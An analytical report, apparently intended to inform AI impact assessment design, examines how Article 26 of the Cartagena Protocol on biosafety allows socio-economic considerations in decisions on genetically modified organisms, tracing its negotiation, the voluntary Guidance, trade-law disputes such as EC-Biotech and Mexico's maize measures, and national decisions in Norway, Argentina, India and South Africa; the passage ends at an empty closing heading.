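# Socio-economic considerations in biosafety approvals as a model for AI impact assessment

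## What Article 26 permits and how it was negotiated

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. Governments adopted it in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on conserving and using living nature, and it entered into force in 2003. The Protocol's term for them is living modified organism (LMO), meaning a living organism with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Seeds, trees and fish can all qualify, but cooking oil from modified maize does not because nothing in it is alive.

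Most of the Protocol concerns safety. A Party (a state or regional organisation that has joined the treaty) must base its decision to admit an LMO on a risk assessment, the scientific evaluation of possible harm to biological diversity and human health. Article 26 also allows a Party to weigh socio-economic considerations, roughly the effects of the organism on livelihoods, markets, culture and communities. The treaty does not define the phrase, and governments argued for more than four years over whether to include it.

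An AI impact assessment is a documented study of an AI system's likely effects on people and society. Those who design the assessment have to decide whether it should cover only technical safety (whether the system works reliably, resists misuse and avoids severe harm) or also effects on jobs, markets and communities. Biosafety regulators have faced a similar choice for more than twenty years.

### How an import decision runs

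When a seed company wants to sell modified maize in a country whose farmers still grow many local varieties, the shipment falls under the "advance informed agreement" procedure because the seed will be planted. As Tsioumani (2021) explains in *Biosafety*, the exporting side gives written notice before the first shipment, with a minimum set of facts about the organism and a risk assessment. The importing Party has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to send its decision to the notifier and to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's information exchange. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Failure to respond does not count as consent, and the Party may refuse the import even when the evidence on adverse effects is insufficient.

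A different procedure applies to maize grain for food, feed or processing. A Party that approves such grain for its own market reports the decision and the risk assessment to the Clearing-House, and importing countries can then decide under their own laws whether to import it.

Article 26 applies when regulators make a decision. It adds no stage or deadline to the procedure and does not explain how regulators should use it. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003), a legal commentary that drew on workshops with negotiators, notes this lack of guidance and suggests that authorities could build social and economic effects into their procedures for assessing and managing risk. They could also consult the public before deciding, especially the communities where the field trial or planting would take place.

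### Article 26(1), phrase by phrase

Two scenarios for the maize, which may hurt the same households, help to show what the clause covers. In the first, farmers switch to the modified seed and stop planting their local varieties, which then disappear from the district. In the second, large growers use the modified seed to produce grain at lower cost and the market price falls, so small farmers who keep planting their usual varieties earn less.

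Under Article 26, as published on the Convention on Biological Diversity's web page *Article 26. Socio-Economic Considerations*, Parties "may take into account" socio-economic considerations. They are free to ignore them, or to consider them if they meet the other conditions in the same sentence. Some scholars and the biotechnology industry emphasise that the clause is voluntary. Catacora-Vargas (2012), in *Socio-Economic Considerations under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, objects that this makes it sound minor, and reads "may" as recognising a sovereign right. The paper cites Khwaja, one of the negotiators, who described the purpose as "to empower Parties of import" to analyse possible harm to their social and economic conditions. It also cites Article 2(4), which preserves each Party's freedom to protect biological diversity more strictly than the Protocol requires. The two readings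 are nearly the same in law. Neither specifies how much weight the considerations should get, so the text would allow a regulator to treat the loss of local maize as decisive or as a minor addition to the risk assessment.

Parties may use this permission only in ways "consistent with their international obligations". According to Mackenzie and colleagues, countries that feared new trade barriers insisted on these words. A World Trade Organization member that refuses the displacing maize must therefore be able to justify the refusal under trade rules as well as under the Protocol.

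The phrase "arising from the impact" narrows the clause most. It requires that an LMO affect, or have the potential to affect, the conservation or sustainable use of biological diversity, and that the social or economic effect follow from that impact. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that "not all socio-economic considerations may be taken into account". The displacing maize meets the requirement because local varieties vanish, and households that used to save their own seed lose a free supply that suited their soil. The cheap maize does not meet it, because the farmers' income falls while the diversity in their fields stays the same.

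An intermediate case is harder. Suppose the price of maize drops so far that small farmers stop growing it and their varieties disappear. On a literal reading, a regulator could count the effects of losing those varieties, but not the fall in income that caused the loss. Catacora-Vargas would go further, arguing that people's use of biological diversity is inherently social, cultural and economic, so any effect on "sustainable use" already has economic content. That argument helps justify counting the lost income here. It is much weaker where maize becomes cheaper but nobody's use of any variety changes, and Catacora-Vargas accepts that the considerations must relate to biological diversity. Parties still disagree over whether to read the article narrowly, admitting only effects that follow from a change in biological diversity, or broadly, admitting social and economic effects more widely.

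Article 26(1) ends by singling out "the value of biological diversity to indigenous and local communities", but it introduces the phrase with "especially", so other people's losses count too. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that a regulator might examine whether the biological resources in a community's area will continue to exist, whether the community will lose access to them, and whether traditions and knowledge will die out as a result. A village that keeps its own maize for ceremonies has a strong claim against imported maize that would displace it. The village has no better claim than anyone else against maize that is merely cheaper, because the phrase covers the value of biological diversity to the community, not the community's income in general.

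Article 26(2) is broader than Article 26(1) but weaker. It encourages Parties to cooperate on research and information exchange on "any socio-economic impacts" of LMOs, with no mention of biological diversity. A study of how the cheap maize affects rural incomes would qualify. But the paragraph only encourages such work, and the findings would not by themselves be grounds for refusing an import. The Parties took up this easier paragraph first. A Convention on Biological Diversity note for their second meeting gave cooperation on research as the focus.

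### From Madrid to a bracketed draft, 1995–1998

Government experts met in Madrid in July 1995 to consider whether the world needed a biosafety protocol, and reached no consensus on socio-economic effects. The fullest account of the negotiations that followed is the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003), which the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a London organisation, compiled mainly from the official papers. A working group chaired by Veit Koester of Denmark met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. At its first session, most developed countries thought socio-economic effects had little relevance and needed no further study. Some developing countries responded with a list that included income distribution, the erosion of agricultural diversity, and threats to the cultural and religious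 order of some countries. Delegates could not agree even to ask the secretariat for a study, and asked for a bibliography instead.

The African Group, the bloc of African states, made the most detailed proposal in May 1997. It included socio-economic factors throughout the draft, from the objectives to liability, and listed many effects for the risk assessment to cover. These included threats to traditional crops and farmers' varieties, the replacement of these crops and of indigenous technologies by biotechnology, the costs of lost employment and market opportunities, and effects contrary to a community's social, cultural, ethical or religious values. Because such effects can take years to appear, the Group also wanted seven years' notice before an export. This proposal would have covered both kinds of maize.

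Developing countries had concrete reasons for wanting the clause. Bolivia argued that in countries rich in biological diversity, or where a crop has its greatest genetic variety, LMOs could deplete that variety and threaten livelihoods. Mexico, where maize originated, stressed the impact on centres of origin. Most developed countries considered social and economic effects a matter of domestic policy, hard to quantify for an import decision, and too vague and country-specific to have their own article. Supporters of the clause also recognised that these effects were hard to measure. The Biotechnology Working Group's *The Biosafety Protocol and the Importance of Socio-Economic Impacts* (1997) conceded that the science behind environmental risk assessment cannot measure socio-economic impact, and concluded that regulators should bring in other sciences. National differences seem a weaker reason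 for leaving the subject out, because they are also a reason to let each country decide for itself, which is close to what the final text does.

In October 1997 the third session produced a draft with four versions of the article, plus the option of having none. One version followed the African proposal. Another required attention to "socio-economic imperatives" at all levels of the Protocol, including the displacement of crops, cultures and livelihoods. A more modest version stated that conditions varied considerably between Parties and therefore encouraged research, much as Article 26(2) does now. By the end of the fourth session, in February 1998, two versions remained, still with the option of no article. The shorter one provided only for appropriate consideration of the socio-economic consequences of an LMO's adverse consequences, apparently the first appearance of the two-link chain.

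The fifth session, in August 1998, merged everything into a single article full of square brackets, which negotiators use to mark text not yet agreed. The United Nations' *Transport of Living Modified Organisms (LMO)* (1998) reproduces it. Under this draft the Parties "shall ensure" that risk management gives proper consideration to the socio-economic impacts of LMOs on the importing country. The draft did not require those impacts to arise from effects on biological diversity, so it would have covered the cheap maize. Under a separate paragraph on lost markets, a country planning to use an LMO to make something it had previously imported would have to warn the exporting country and, if the exporter was a developing country, give it financial and technical help. Even this paragraph's stated purpose was to conserve the biological diversity that might suffer. The objective, the scope, the import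 decision and the risk-assessment annex also contained bracketed references to social and economic effects. The session's report recorded "a shared sympathy for the subject" but no agreement on whether, where or how to deal with it.

### The Chair's text and the last changes, 1999–2000

When delegates arrived in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the draft still contained more than 670 square brackets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000). Koester replaced the draft with a clean text of his own, and most of Article 26 comes from that text and the revisions made over the following days.

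| | Draft of August 1998 | Chair's text, 18 February 1999 | Adopted text, January 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "shall ensure" | "may" | "may" |
| What counts | Socio-economic impacts of LMOs on the importing Party | Socio-economic implications of adverse impacts on biological diversity | Considerations arising from the impact on biological diversity |
| Human health | Not in this article | Included | Not included |
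| Condition about other treaties | None in this article | None in this article | "Consistent with their international obligations" |
| Warning of economic loss | Notice to countries that would lose a market | Early warning for indigenous and local communities | None |
| Risk-assessment annex | Reference in brackets | No reference | No reference |

The duty ("shall") had gone from the draft by the night of 18 February 1999, but the sources differ on what replaced it. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity paraphrases the Chair's text as providing that Parties "should" take the implications into account. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 18 February 1999* (1999), written during the negotiations, has "may", which makes it a permission. It also reports that delegates worked from a faulty version that afternoon and received seven pages of corrections at 9:30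 that evening. Perhaps the faulty version had "should", or perhaps the Secretariat's later summary is imprecise.

The same daily report shows that the corrected Chair's text had already dropped socio-economic considerations from the risk-assessment annex, although the Secretariat's record lists their removal among the final changes. As a result, the risk assessment that every importing Party must have does not have to cover livelihoods, and a regulator who wants a study of them has to obtain it another way. Catacora-Vargas suggests Article 10(3)(c), which lets a Party request additional information before it decides.

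Replacing "adverse impact" with "impact" slightly widened the clause. A regulator no longer has to classify a change in biological diversity as harm before considering its socio-economic effects, and the wording also allows it to count gains, such as those from a maize that needs less spraying and spares the insects around it. Removing human health narrowed the clause. Health risks stayed in the Protocol's objective and in the risk assessment, but Article 26 no longer covers the economic cost of illness unless the illness results from a change in biological diversity.

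Many delegations, especially from developing countries, were unhappy with the Chair's wording at first but, according to the Secretariat's record, eventually accepted it "with little discussion". The official report of the meeting shows more friction. On 24 February the Miami Group, a bloc of exporters comprising Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, proposed a narrower article that would have restored "adverse", confined the clause to risk management and left out indigenous and local communities. The Like-Minded Group, which contained most developing countries, disclosed that it had offered to give up its demand for broader socio-economic content, in particular an early-warning system for commodities about to lose their market, if the import procedure covered all LMOs. It had not obtained that concession. The European Union's package of amendments did not change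 the article. All the groups agreed that the essential disputes were about three other articles, which dealt with scope, the import procedure and the relation to other treaties. Socio-economic considerations had become something to bargain with, which may explain why so few delegations fought over the final wording.

The Cartagena meeting broke up without a treaty. When it resumed in Montreal in January 2000, negotiators added the reference to each Party's "domestic measures implementing the Protocol" during the last informal consultations, under Ambassador Nobs of Switzerland. This lets a country also rely on Article 26 when it decides on grain imports under its own biosafety law. Governments adopted the Protocol in the early hours of 29 January.

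Developed and developing countries agreed on the wording of Article 26 but, according to Mackenzie and colleagues, never discussed at any length how to approach socio-economic considerations in practice. Mackenzie and colleagues expected that the meeting of the Parties, the Protocol's governing body, would have to return to the subject. It did, and in November 2018 the Parties "took note" of a voluntary Guidance on assessment, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Socioeconomic considerations* (2024).

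## The dispute over scope, method and trade law

Both sides of the dispute over Article 26 accept that a regulator may count the losses from the maize that displaces other varieties. They disagree about whether it may also count the losses from the cheap maize, and they struggled for more than a decade to agree on how a regulator should study either kind of loss.

### The two readings against the text

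José Falck-Zepeda, an agricultural economist at the International Food Policy Research Institute, favours the narrow reading, which requires a change in biological diversity first. So does the Global Industry Coalition, which represents biotechnology companies at the Protocol's meetings. Catacora-Vargas, several African states, Bolivia and Norway favour the broad reading.

The wording of the Protocol mostly supports the narrow reading. Article 10 requires import decisions to accord with the risk assessment, and Article 26 adds a limited permission to that rule. If the permission covered every social and economic effect, the words "arising from the impact" would be unnecessary. The negotiators also had a draft without those words in August 1998 and did not adopt it.

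Supporters of the broad reading rely more on the surrounding treaties. The Convention on Biological Diversity defines sustainable use partly by whether living resources can keep meeting the needs and aspirations of present and future generations, a test that is social as well as biological. The Convention's *Socio-economic Considerations (Article 26)* (2016) records an online discussion in which some government-nominated experts argued that Article 26 has its roots in the Convention and is linked to Articles 1 and 4 of the Protocol, which set out its objective and scope. Others disagreed. The link would matter because Articles 1 and 4 mention human health, which Article 26 does not, and because the Convention has its own provisions on traditional knowledge and customary use.

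Even if the link holds, it does not cover the case of the cheap maize. Articles 1 and 4 are about organisms that may harm biological diversity, and the Convention's definition of sustainable use depends on whether diversity declines over the long term. The surrounding treaties therefore support counting a broad range of consequences once diversity changes, but a change in diversity is still needed. The narrow reading is also less restrictive than it may sound, because the Convention counts diversity within a species. The loss of a farmer's maize variety therefore qualifies even if maize as a species is in no danger.

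National laws often go further than Article 26. Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, which predates the Protocol, makes social benefit, sustainable development and ethics part of the decision. The Protocol does not forbid such laws, but it gives them limited support because Article 2(4) covers stricter protection of biological diversity, not the protection of farmers' incomes from cheaper grain. A government that refuses the cheap maize can therefore rely little on the Protocol when defending the refusal under its other treaties.

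### The attempt to agree a method

In 2012 the Parties created an expert group to develop "conceptual clarity" about Article 26(1), a modest task that reflected how little they agreed on. The group met in Seoul in February 2014 and produced the elements of a framework. The Parties extended its mandate that year but did not provide enough money for another meeting, so the experts revised the framework online in May and June 2016. They recommended that the Parties "welcome" the revised framework. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *What has been done on socio-economic considerations*, the Parties "took note" of it instead. In treaty practice, taking note of a document acknowledges it without endorsing its content.

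The experts finally met in person in Ljubljana in October 2017. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Socio-economic Considerations* (2017) lists 23 experts from Parties and five from observers. Catacora-Vargas attended for Bolivia, and the observers included the Global Industry Coalition and Third World Network, an advocacy organisation critical of genetically modified crops. The co-chairs, Andreas Heissenberger of Austria and Ranjini Warrier of India, had drafted a text about how to carry out an assessment. They left open what to measure because, Heissenberger explained, the choice of effects depended too much on regional and national circumstances. Leaving that choice open allowed people who disagreed about the scope of Article 26 to work on the same document.

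Some experts in the group wanted the Guidance to mention the precautionary approach, the principle that a government may act against possible harm before the science is certain. Others agreed that precaution was important but argued that it concerns the decision, whereas the Guidance concerns the assessment that comes before it. The group left the precautionary approach out but included a principle that a lack of knowledge about socio-economic effects does not necessarily indicate a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect.

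The objectors had a reasonable point about the order of events, but the omission creates a practical problem. Article 10(6) of the Protocol lets a Party act when the evidence on harm to biological diversity is uncertain, so a regulator could use it when nobody knows whether local maize will disappear. The article does not mention uncertainty about what households would lose if the maize disappeared, and the Guidance has no rule for that case.

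One expert also opposed giving examples of the effects that an assessment might cover. The report does not name the expert or give a reason, but the first example on the list is "effects on income", which the narrow reading would exclude unless they follow from a change in biological diversity.

Several principles changed between the online framework and the Ljubljana text:

| Subject | Framework of 2016 | Draft Guidance of 2017 |
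|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Use of the considerations should be "clear, transparent, and non-discriminatory" | No such principle |
| Causes of change in diversity | Many factors, including socio-economic ones, can influence it | No such statement |
| Standard of evidence | No general standard | "Science-based and evidence-based", with "defendable results" |
| Relation to risk assessment | Distinct processes, run together or in sequence | May also form one integrated process |
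| Reopening the assessment | Should follow new scientific evidence | May follow new information or a change in national policy |

The second row bears on the intermediate case, in which a price collapse leads small farmers to abandon their varieties. The 2016 framework at least acknowledged that economic pressure can reduce diversity, so a regulator could have cited it when examining the price collapse as a cause. The 2017 text removed that acknowledgement. But it gave regulators more freedom in other respects, because a government could now reopen an assessment when its policy changed, even if the science had not.

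In November 2018, the Parties took note of the voluntary Guidance and invited governments to submit their experience of using it. They received 16 submissions, of which 14 came from Parties, one from the United States, which is not a Party, and one from Third World Network. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Supplementing the Guidance on the Assessment of Socio-Economic Considerations* (2019) notes that China, France, Nigeria and Norway, among others, described actual cases, while New Zealand cited many past decisions. None of the submissions drew on experience of using the Guidance. The experts who met in Vienna in December 2019 attributed this to the short time governments had had, and some also blamed limited capacity.

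The supplement the experts wrote in Vienna is thin as a result. It sorts the submissions by the stages of the Guidance and adds a few examples, such as changes in secondary pests, effects on pollinators, and the interests of farmers who do not adopt the new seed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Socio-economic Considerations (Article 26)* (2021), which reproduces the supplement, also records the group's view that the submissions did not represent the available experience. Many described national practice that had not necessarily developed under Article 26(1). The submissions are better evidence that governments assess social effects in their own ways than that the Guidance helps them do it.

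The secretariat proposed that the Parties "welcome" the experts' work and "encourage" governments to cooperate, including regionally. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Socio-economic considerations (Article 26)* (2022), which the Parties adopted in Montreal, instead "takes note with appreciation" of the work and "invites" cooperation, and does not mention regions in that paragraph. It again asks for experience in using the Guidance. In the Convention's decision from Cali in October 2024, the Parties welcomed what governments had sent but recognised "that limited information was submitted". They asked governments to include their experience in their next national reports and the secretariat to prepare a synthesis for the following meeting. Neither decision gave the expert group new work.

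That meeting took place in Yerevan in October 2026. A search in early December found no text of a decision on socio-economic considerations. The official press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mentions a decision on the risk assessment of LMOs but nothing on this item. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) relays a count of eight Protocol decisions adopted on 23 October but does not list them. The Parties may have adopted a short decision that neither account identifies.

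### The Guidance step by step

The Guidance has three stages. A government that receives an application to import the displacing maize would begin with preparation, led by regulators. They identify the relevant laws and the country's protection goals, meaning what it has committed to protect, and work out how those goals relate to its social and economic objectives. If national law does not cover local crop varieties, they can derive a goal from the Protocol or the Convention. They also list the information they need, find out what is missing, and decide who should take part.

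Regulators then set the scope, starting from a statement of the problem and choosing effects from five areas: economic, social, ecological, cultural (including traditional, religious and ethical matters) and human health. They include ecological and health effects only if the risk assessment has not already covered them. This brings health back into socio-economic considerations, from which negotiators had removed it in 2000. Regulators can also set the period, the geographical area, the level of analysis and the alternatives for comparison. The Guidance advises them to fix the scope at the start so that the process is credible and transparent.

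The result of an assessment can depend on its scope. An assessment of a single farm over one season may favour the maize that displaces other varieties, because farmers who switch get a larger harvest. An assessment of the whole district over ten years would also count the cost of buying seed every year and the loss of varieties suited to dry soil. The Guidance lists time scale and level of analysis as points to consider but does not recommend a choice for either.

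Regulators, outside assessors or both may carry out the assessment, and they may consult the people affected. The Guidance does not specify whether the seed company may act as the assessor, who pays, or how long the work may take. It accepts both forecasts made before a decision and studies of effects after release. Statistics, surveys, published research and traditional or local knowledge can serve as data. Methods should be based on science and evidence, or on "other accepted approaches" where scientific methods do not apply, subject to national practice. A record of how villagers exchange seed could therefore count if the assessors collected it reliably and openly.

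For each effect, the assessors may examine its likelihood, size, duration and reversibility, whether it is good or bad, and which groups experience it, especially vulnerable groups and indigenous peoples. They may also examine the "relation between the impact of the living modified organism and the socio-economic effects". Under the narrow reading, that relation determines whether Article 26 applies. The Guidance makes it one item on an optional list, although the introduction repeats the treaty's restriction in full. The text therefore offers support for both readings, which probably helped the group agree on it.

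Regulators then evaluate the results. They can compare the maize with available alternatives, identify who gains and who loses, note the uncertainties, and check whether the claimed benefits and harms are real. They may show the findings to the people consulted, and any response should go into the final report for the decision makers. The last stage, after the decision, includes a review when new information appears or policy changes, and optional monitoring.

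The Guidance has no common unit for comparing a larger harvest with the loss of a ceremonial variety, and no threshold at which a loss justifies refusal. It does not explain how to combine the social findings with the risk assessment when they conflict. Where national law requires it, the assessment should involve indigenous peoples and obtain their free, prior and informed consent to taking part, and their views on introducing the organism into their territories. The Guidance does not give them a veto over the import. Two governments could follow every step for the same maize and reach opposite decisions, because each state sets its own goals. An exporter would have little basis in the Guidance for challenging either decision, and would be more likely to turn to trade law.

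### The limits set by trade law

The first principle of the Guidance is that the use of socio-economic considerations must be consistent with trade, environmental and human rights agreements, but these can conflict. A country that has accepted the International Labour Organization's convention on indigenous peoples may have to consult communities at length, while its trade agreements require it to finish approvals promptly. The Protocol's preamble does little to resolve such conflicts, because it states both that the Protocol does not change existing treaty rights and that it is not subordinate to other treaties.

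The most important trade rules are in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement). Members must base measures that protect human, animal or plant life or health on a risk assessment, and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, a member can act provisionally but must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The agreement allows some economic factors. In assessing a pest or disease, for instance, a government considers lost production and sales and the cost of control. The allowed factors do not include a fall in the price of maize because foreign growers have become more efficient.

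A WTO panel applied these rules to modified crops in 2006, in *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (EC-Biotech). The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained that the European Communities had stopped approving such products. The panel found that the European Communities had in practice imposed a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications the panel examined. It also ruled against bans that six member states had kept on products already approved at European level, because no adequate risk assessment supported them. The panel rejected the European argument that part of the delay was justified because new labelling and traceability rules were still being prepared. A country that suspended imports until it had worked out a method for socio-economic assessment would face the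 same objection.

The European Communities also asked the panel to interpret the WTO agreements in the light of the Cartagena Protocol. International law requires a tribunal interpreting a treaty to take account of other rules that apply between the parties, and the panel read "the parties" to mean every WTO member. The United States had not joined the Protocol, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it, so the panel held that it had no duty to consider the Protocol. Critics point out that almost no environmental treaty could meet this test, because the WTO has so many members. In practice, Article 26 therefore offers an importing country weak protection against the major exporters that have stayed outside the Protocol.

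The dispute over Mexico's maize measures was closer to the concerns behind Article 26. In February 2023 Mexico banned modified maize in dough and tortillas and ordered its gradual replacement in other food and in animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has its own chapter on sanitary measures. Mexico argued that the measures protected the health of a population that eats maize every day, and that imported grain could spread modified genes into native maize. It also argued that it had to protect the indigenous and farming communities that conserve native varieties and whose culture depends on them. It invoked the treaty's exceptions for public morals, for conserving natural resources and for legal obligations to indigenous peoples.

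In December 2024 the panel upheld the American claims. It found that Mexico had not based the measures on an appropriate risk assessment or on relevant scientific principles, and that none of the exceptions justified them. But it suggested that Mexico could pursue its concerns about native maize through a proper risk assessment. The measures were poorly suited to those concerns because they restricted what people ate, whereas modified genes reach native maize when someone plants modified seed or when spilled grain grows near a field. The United States had not challenged Mexico's restrictions on planting.

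Supporters of socio-economic assessment reply that trade law leaves room for measures that do not discriminate. Neither panel held that a government may not study social effects. The EC-Biotech panel faulted delay and missing risk assessments, and expressly did not decide whether modified crops are safe or "like" conventional ones. WTO members may also choose their own level of protection, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has exceptions for public morals and for conserving natural resources. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a European ban on seal products could be necessary to protect public morals, a concern that toxicological tests cannot establish. The ban still failed because the European Union had not applied its exception for indigenous hunters even-handedly.

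This reply is fairly convincing for the displacing maize. A country could protect districts rich in local varieties against any seed likely to replace them, whether imported or domestic, modified or conventional. Such a rule would be easier to defend than one aimed only at imported LMOs. Unfortunately, the experts dropped "non-discriminatory" from the Guidance in 2017, although this requirement remains in the trade agreements. The reply is much less convincing for the cheap maize, since a ban that shields local growers from a lower price is close to what trade agreements exist to prevent. A government worried about those farmers would take less legal risk by paying them support within WTO limits, or by raising its tariff if its commitments allow.

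Mexico withdrew the two measures in February 2025. In March it amended its constitution to prohibit planting genetically modified maize, whichever country the seed comes from.

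## What happened when regulators weighed social and economic effects

Mexico settled its question in the constitution, but most governments weigh social and economic effects one application at a time, if at all. The best count of how many do so comes from the reports that Parties file on how they carry out the Protocol. The latest reports were due on 28 February 2026. By June, 135 Parties (78%) had filed, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists the reports' questions, including whether a Party takes socio-economic considerations into account in its decisions. A search in early December found no published totals for the answers, so the latest available figures come from the previous round.

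### What governments report

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) covers reports filed by 15 January 2020. Among Parties with data that could be compared over time, 37 (52%) had specific approaches or requirements for taking socio-economic considerations into account, up 10 percentage points from the first measurement several years earlier.

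Of 93 Parties, 60 had taken decisions on living modified organisms (LMOs) during the reporting period. Of those 60, 27% (about 16 Parties) always took socio-economic considerations into account, 38% did so in some cases and 35% did not. The treaty had 171 Parties at the time.

These figures probably overstate how much governments used Article 26. Only 15 Parties reported a decision on importing an LMO for release into the environment, so many of the 60 must have been deciding something else, such as grain imports or domestic field trials. Governments also assessed themselves, and the form had no question about whether a social or economic effect had changed any outcome. A regulator who read about farm incomes before approving a seed could truthfully answer "always", even if the information had no effect on the decision.

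Rules have spread faster than the research to support them. In Africa, the share of Parties with specific approaches rose by 32 points to 63%, while in Latin America and the Caribbean it fell to 8%. In western Europe and the countries grouped with it, the share was 81%. Yet only 34% of Parties worldwide had used any peer-reviewed research to shape national action on the subject, fewer than before, and all those that had used 50 or more papers were in Europe or the western group. In written comments, Parties complained of scarce data and asked for local studies, and one wanted help to build the capacity to carry out assessments.

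### Four designs and four decisions

National laws differ in which effects regulators may consider. *Socio-economic Considerations and International Trade Agreements* (Smyth and Falck-Zepeda, 2013) describes Kenya's Biosafety Act of 2009 as directing decision makers to effects that arise from impacts on biological diversity, which is close to the narrow reading of Article 26. In 2006 the Philippines adopted a much wider principle covering social, economic, cultural and ethical matters, and ordered its biosafety committee to write guidelines. The committee had not finished them seven years later, so developers there knew that social effects might count, but not which ones or how.

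The four countries below had all reached the point of deciding on a particular organism.

| Case | Who decided | When social and economic effects came in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: carnations with altered colour | The government, with advice from expert bodies | Together with safety | Approved for sale as cut flowers |
| Argentina: HB4 wheat | A secretary in the agriculture ministry | In a separate market review | Approved in 2020, with sales barred until Brazil accepted imports |
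| India: Bt brinjal | The environment minister | After the expert committee had recommended release | Moratorium in 2010, with no end date |
| South Africa: SpuntaG2 potato | A council of government departments | Together with safety | Refused in 2009 |

**Norway.** Under the Gene Technology Act, the authorities give considerable weight to social benefit and sustainable development once they are satisfied about health and the environment. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, an independent board appointed by the government, advises on these criteria and on ethics. It also asks about the effects on farmers and the environment in the country where the crop grows. A soybean shipment that poses no risk to Norwegian fields can therefore still receive an unfavorable assessment if growing the crop depends on a herbicide that Norway does not allow.

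The carnations were the only modified plants that Norway had cleared for sale by the early 2020s. They met criteria that sound demanding, even though it is hard to argue that a mauve carnation is a major benefit to society. The approval suggests that officials weigh social benefit against risk, and that a trivial benefit is enough when the risk is close to nil. It is harder to learn about the social criteria from the refusals, because objections about health or the environment often accompany them. Modified oilseed rape, for instance, can spill during transport and cross with wild relatives.

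Argentina never ratified the Protocol, so Article 26 does not bind it, but its own system has a formal economic stage. Smyth and Falck-Zepeda note that this stage covers only effects on the country's exports. One body examines the environment, another food safety, and the agriculture ministry's markets office considers whether foreign buyers will accept the product.

HB4 wheat carries a sunflower gene intended to help it tolerate drought. The Argentine company Bioceres developed it with public researchers. Both safety reviews were favourable. But grain exporters warned that traces of an unapproved variety could put all Argentine wheat exports at risk, and Brazil was the largest buyer. In October 2020, the ministry's Resolution 41/2020 approved HB4 on condition that the company did not sell the seed until Brazil authorised imports. Brazil's biosafety commission accepted flour made from the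 wheat in November 2021, and Argentina lifted the condition in May 2022.

An economic consideration clearly settled the date here. The ministry had one question, whether Brazil would buy the wheat, and could wait for an event that would settle it, so nobody had to weigh different kinds of effects against each other. The wait also cost less than 19 months of lost harvests would have, because Bioceres kept growing the wheat with contracted farmers, on roughly 50,000 hectares in 2021, and kept it apart from other grain. But this clarity came with a very narrow view of society. The review protected exporters' sales and left out effects on rural communities and on people who did not want to eat modified bread.

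**India.** Bt brinjal is an aubergine (brinjal in India) with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The gene makes the plant poisonous to a caterpillar that ruins much of the crop. Mahyco, a seed company in which Monsanto held 26%, developed Bt brinjal. In October 2009 the national regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, recommended its release.

Before deciding on the recommendation, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, wrote to state governments and scientists. In January and February 2010 he also held public meetings in seven cities, which about 8,000 people attended. On 9 February he announced a moratorium. He cited scientists' disagreement about whether the tests were adequate, the fact that the company had carried out many of them itself, and objections from the states that grew most of the country's brinjal. He also discussed control of the seed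 supply by a private company, some farmers' success in managing pests without chemicals, and India's many local varieties, which modified plants might affect.

The last of these points clearly fits Article 26. Control of the seed supply fits only if it changes what farmers plant. But Ramesh's condition for ending the moratorium concerned safety. Independent studies had to satisfy both the public and professionals about the crop's long-term effects on health and the environment. Although social and economic objections helped to stop the crop, the company could not get the moratorium lifted by answering them. The decision also did not specify which studies would be enough, who would pay for them or when the government would look again. Because the decision came after the regulator had finished its review, the company had no clear stage at which to return.

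Smyth and Falck-Zepeda report that South Africa's 1997 law lets the authority consider socio-economic effects, especially those on communities near the release site. The Executive Council, which includes officials from several departments, decides after a scientific committee advises it.

The SpuntaG2 potato resists the tuber moth. South Africa's public Agricultural Research Council and Michigan State University developed it with American aid money, partly for small farmers, so the usual objection to corporate control was weaker. The Executive Council still refused general release in 2009. The reasons reported at the time were gaps in the safety data and doubts about the potato's usefulness. Tuber moth was not the main problem for small farmers, who would still have had to spray against other pests, and keeping modified potatoes apart from ordinary ones would have been difficult. The growers'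 organisation feared that customers would stop buying potatoes altogether.

Much of the commentary came from interested parties, including the developers and the African Centre for Biosafety, which campaigned against the potato. Because the council gave several kinds of reason together, it is impossible to tell whether the social and economic ones would have been enough alone. But considering social and economic effects did reveal that the potato solved a problem its intended users did not have, which a safety test could not have shown.

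Argentina was the only country where an economic ground decided the matter by itself, and it delayed the product but did not stop it. In India and South Africa, such grounds accompanied doubts about safety. The cases do not support the fear that social criteria would routinely block organisms that regulators consider safe, but four decisions cannot show how many developers never applied because they expected trouble.

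### What delay costs

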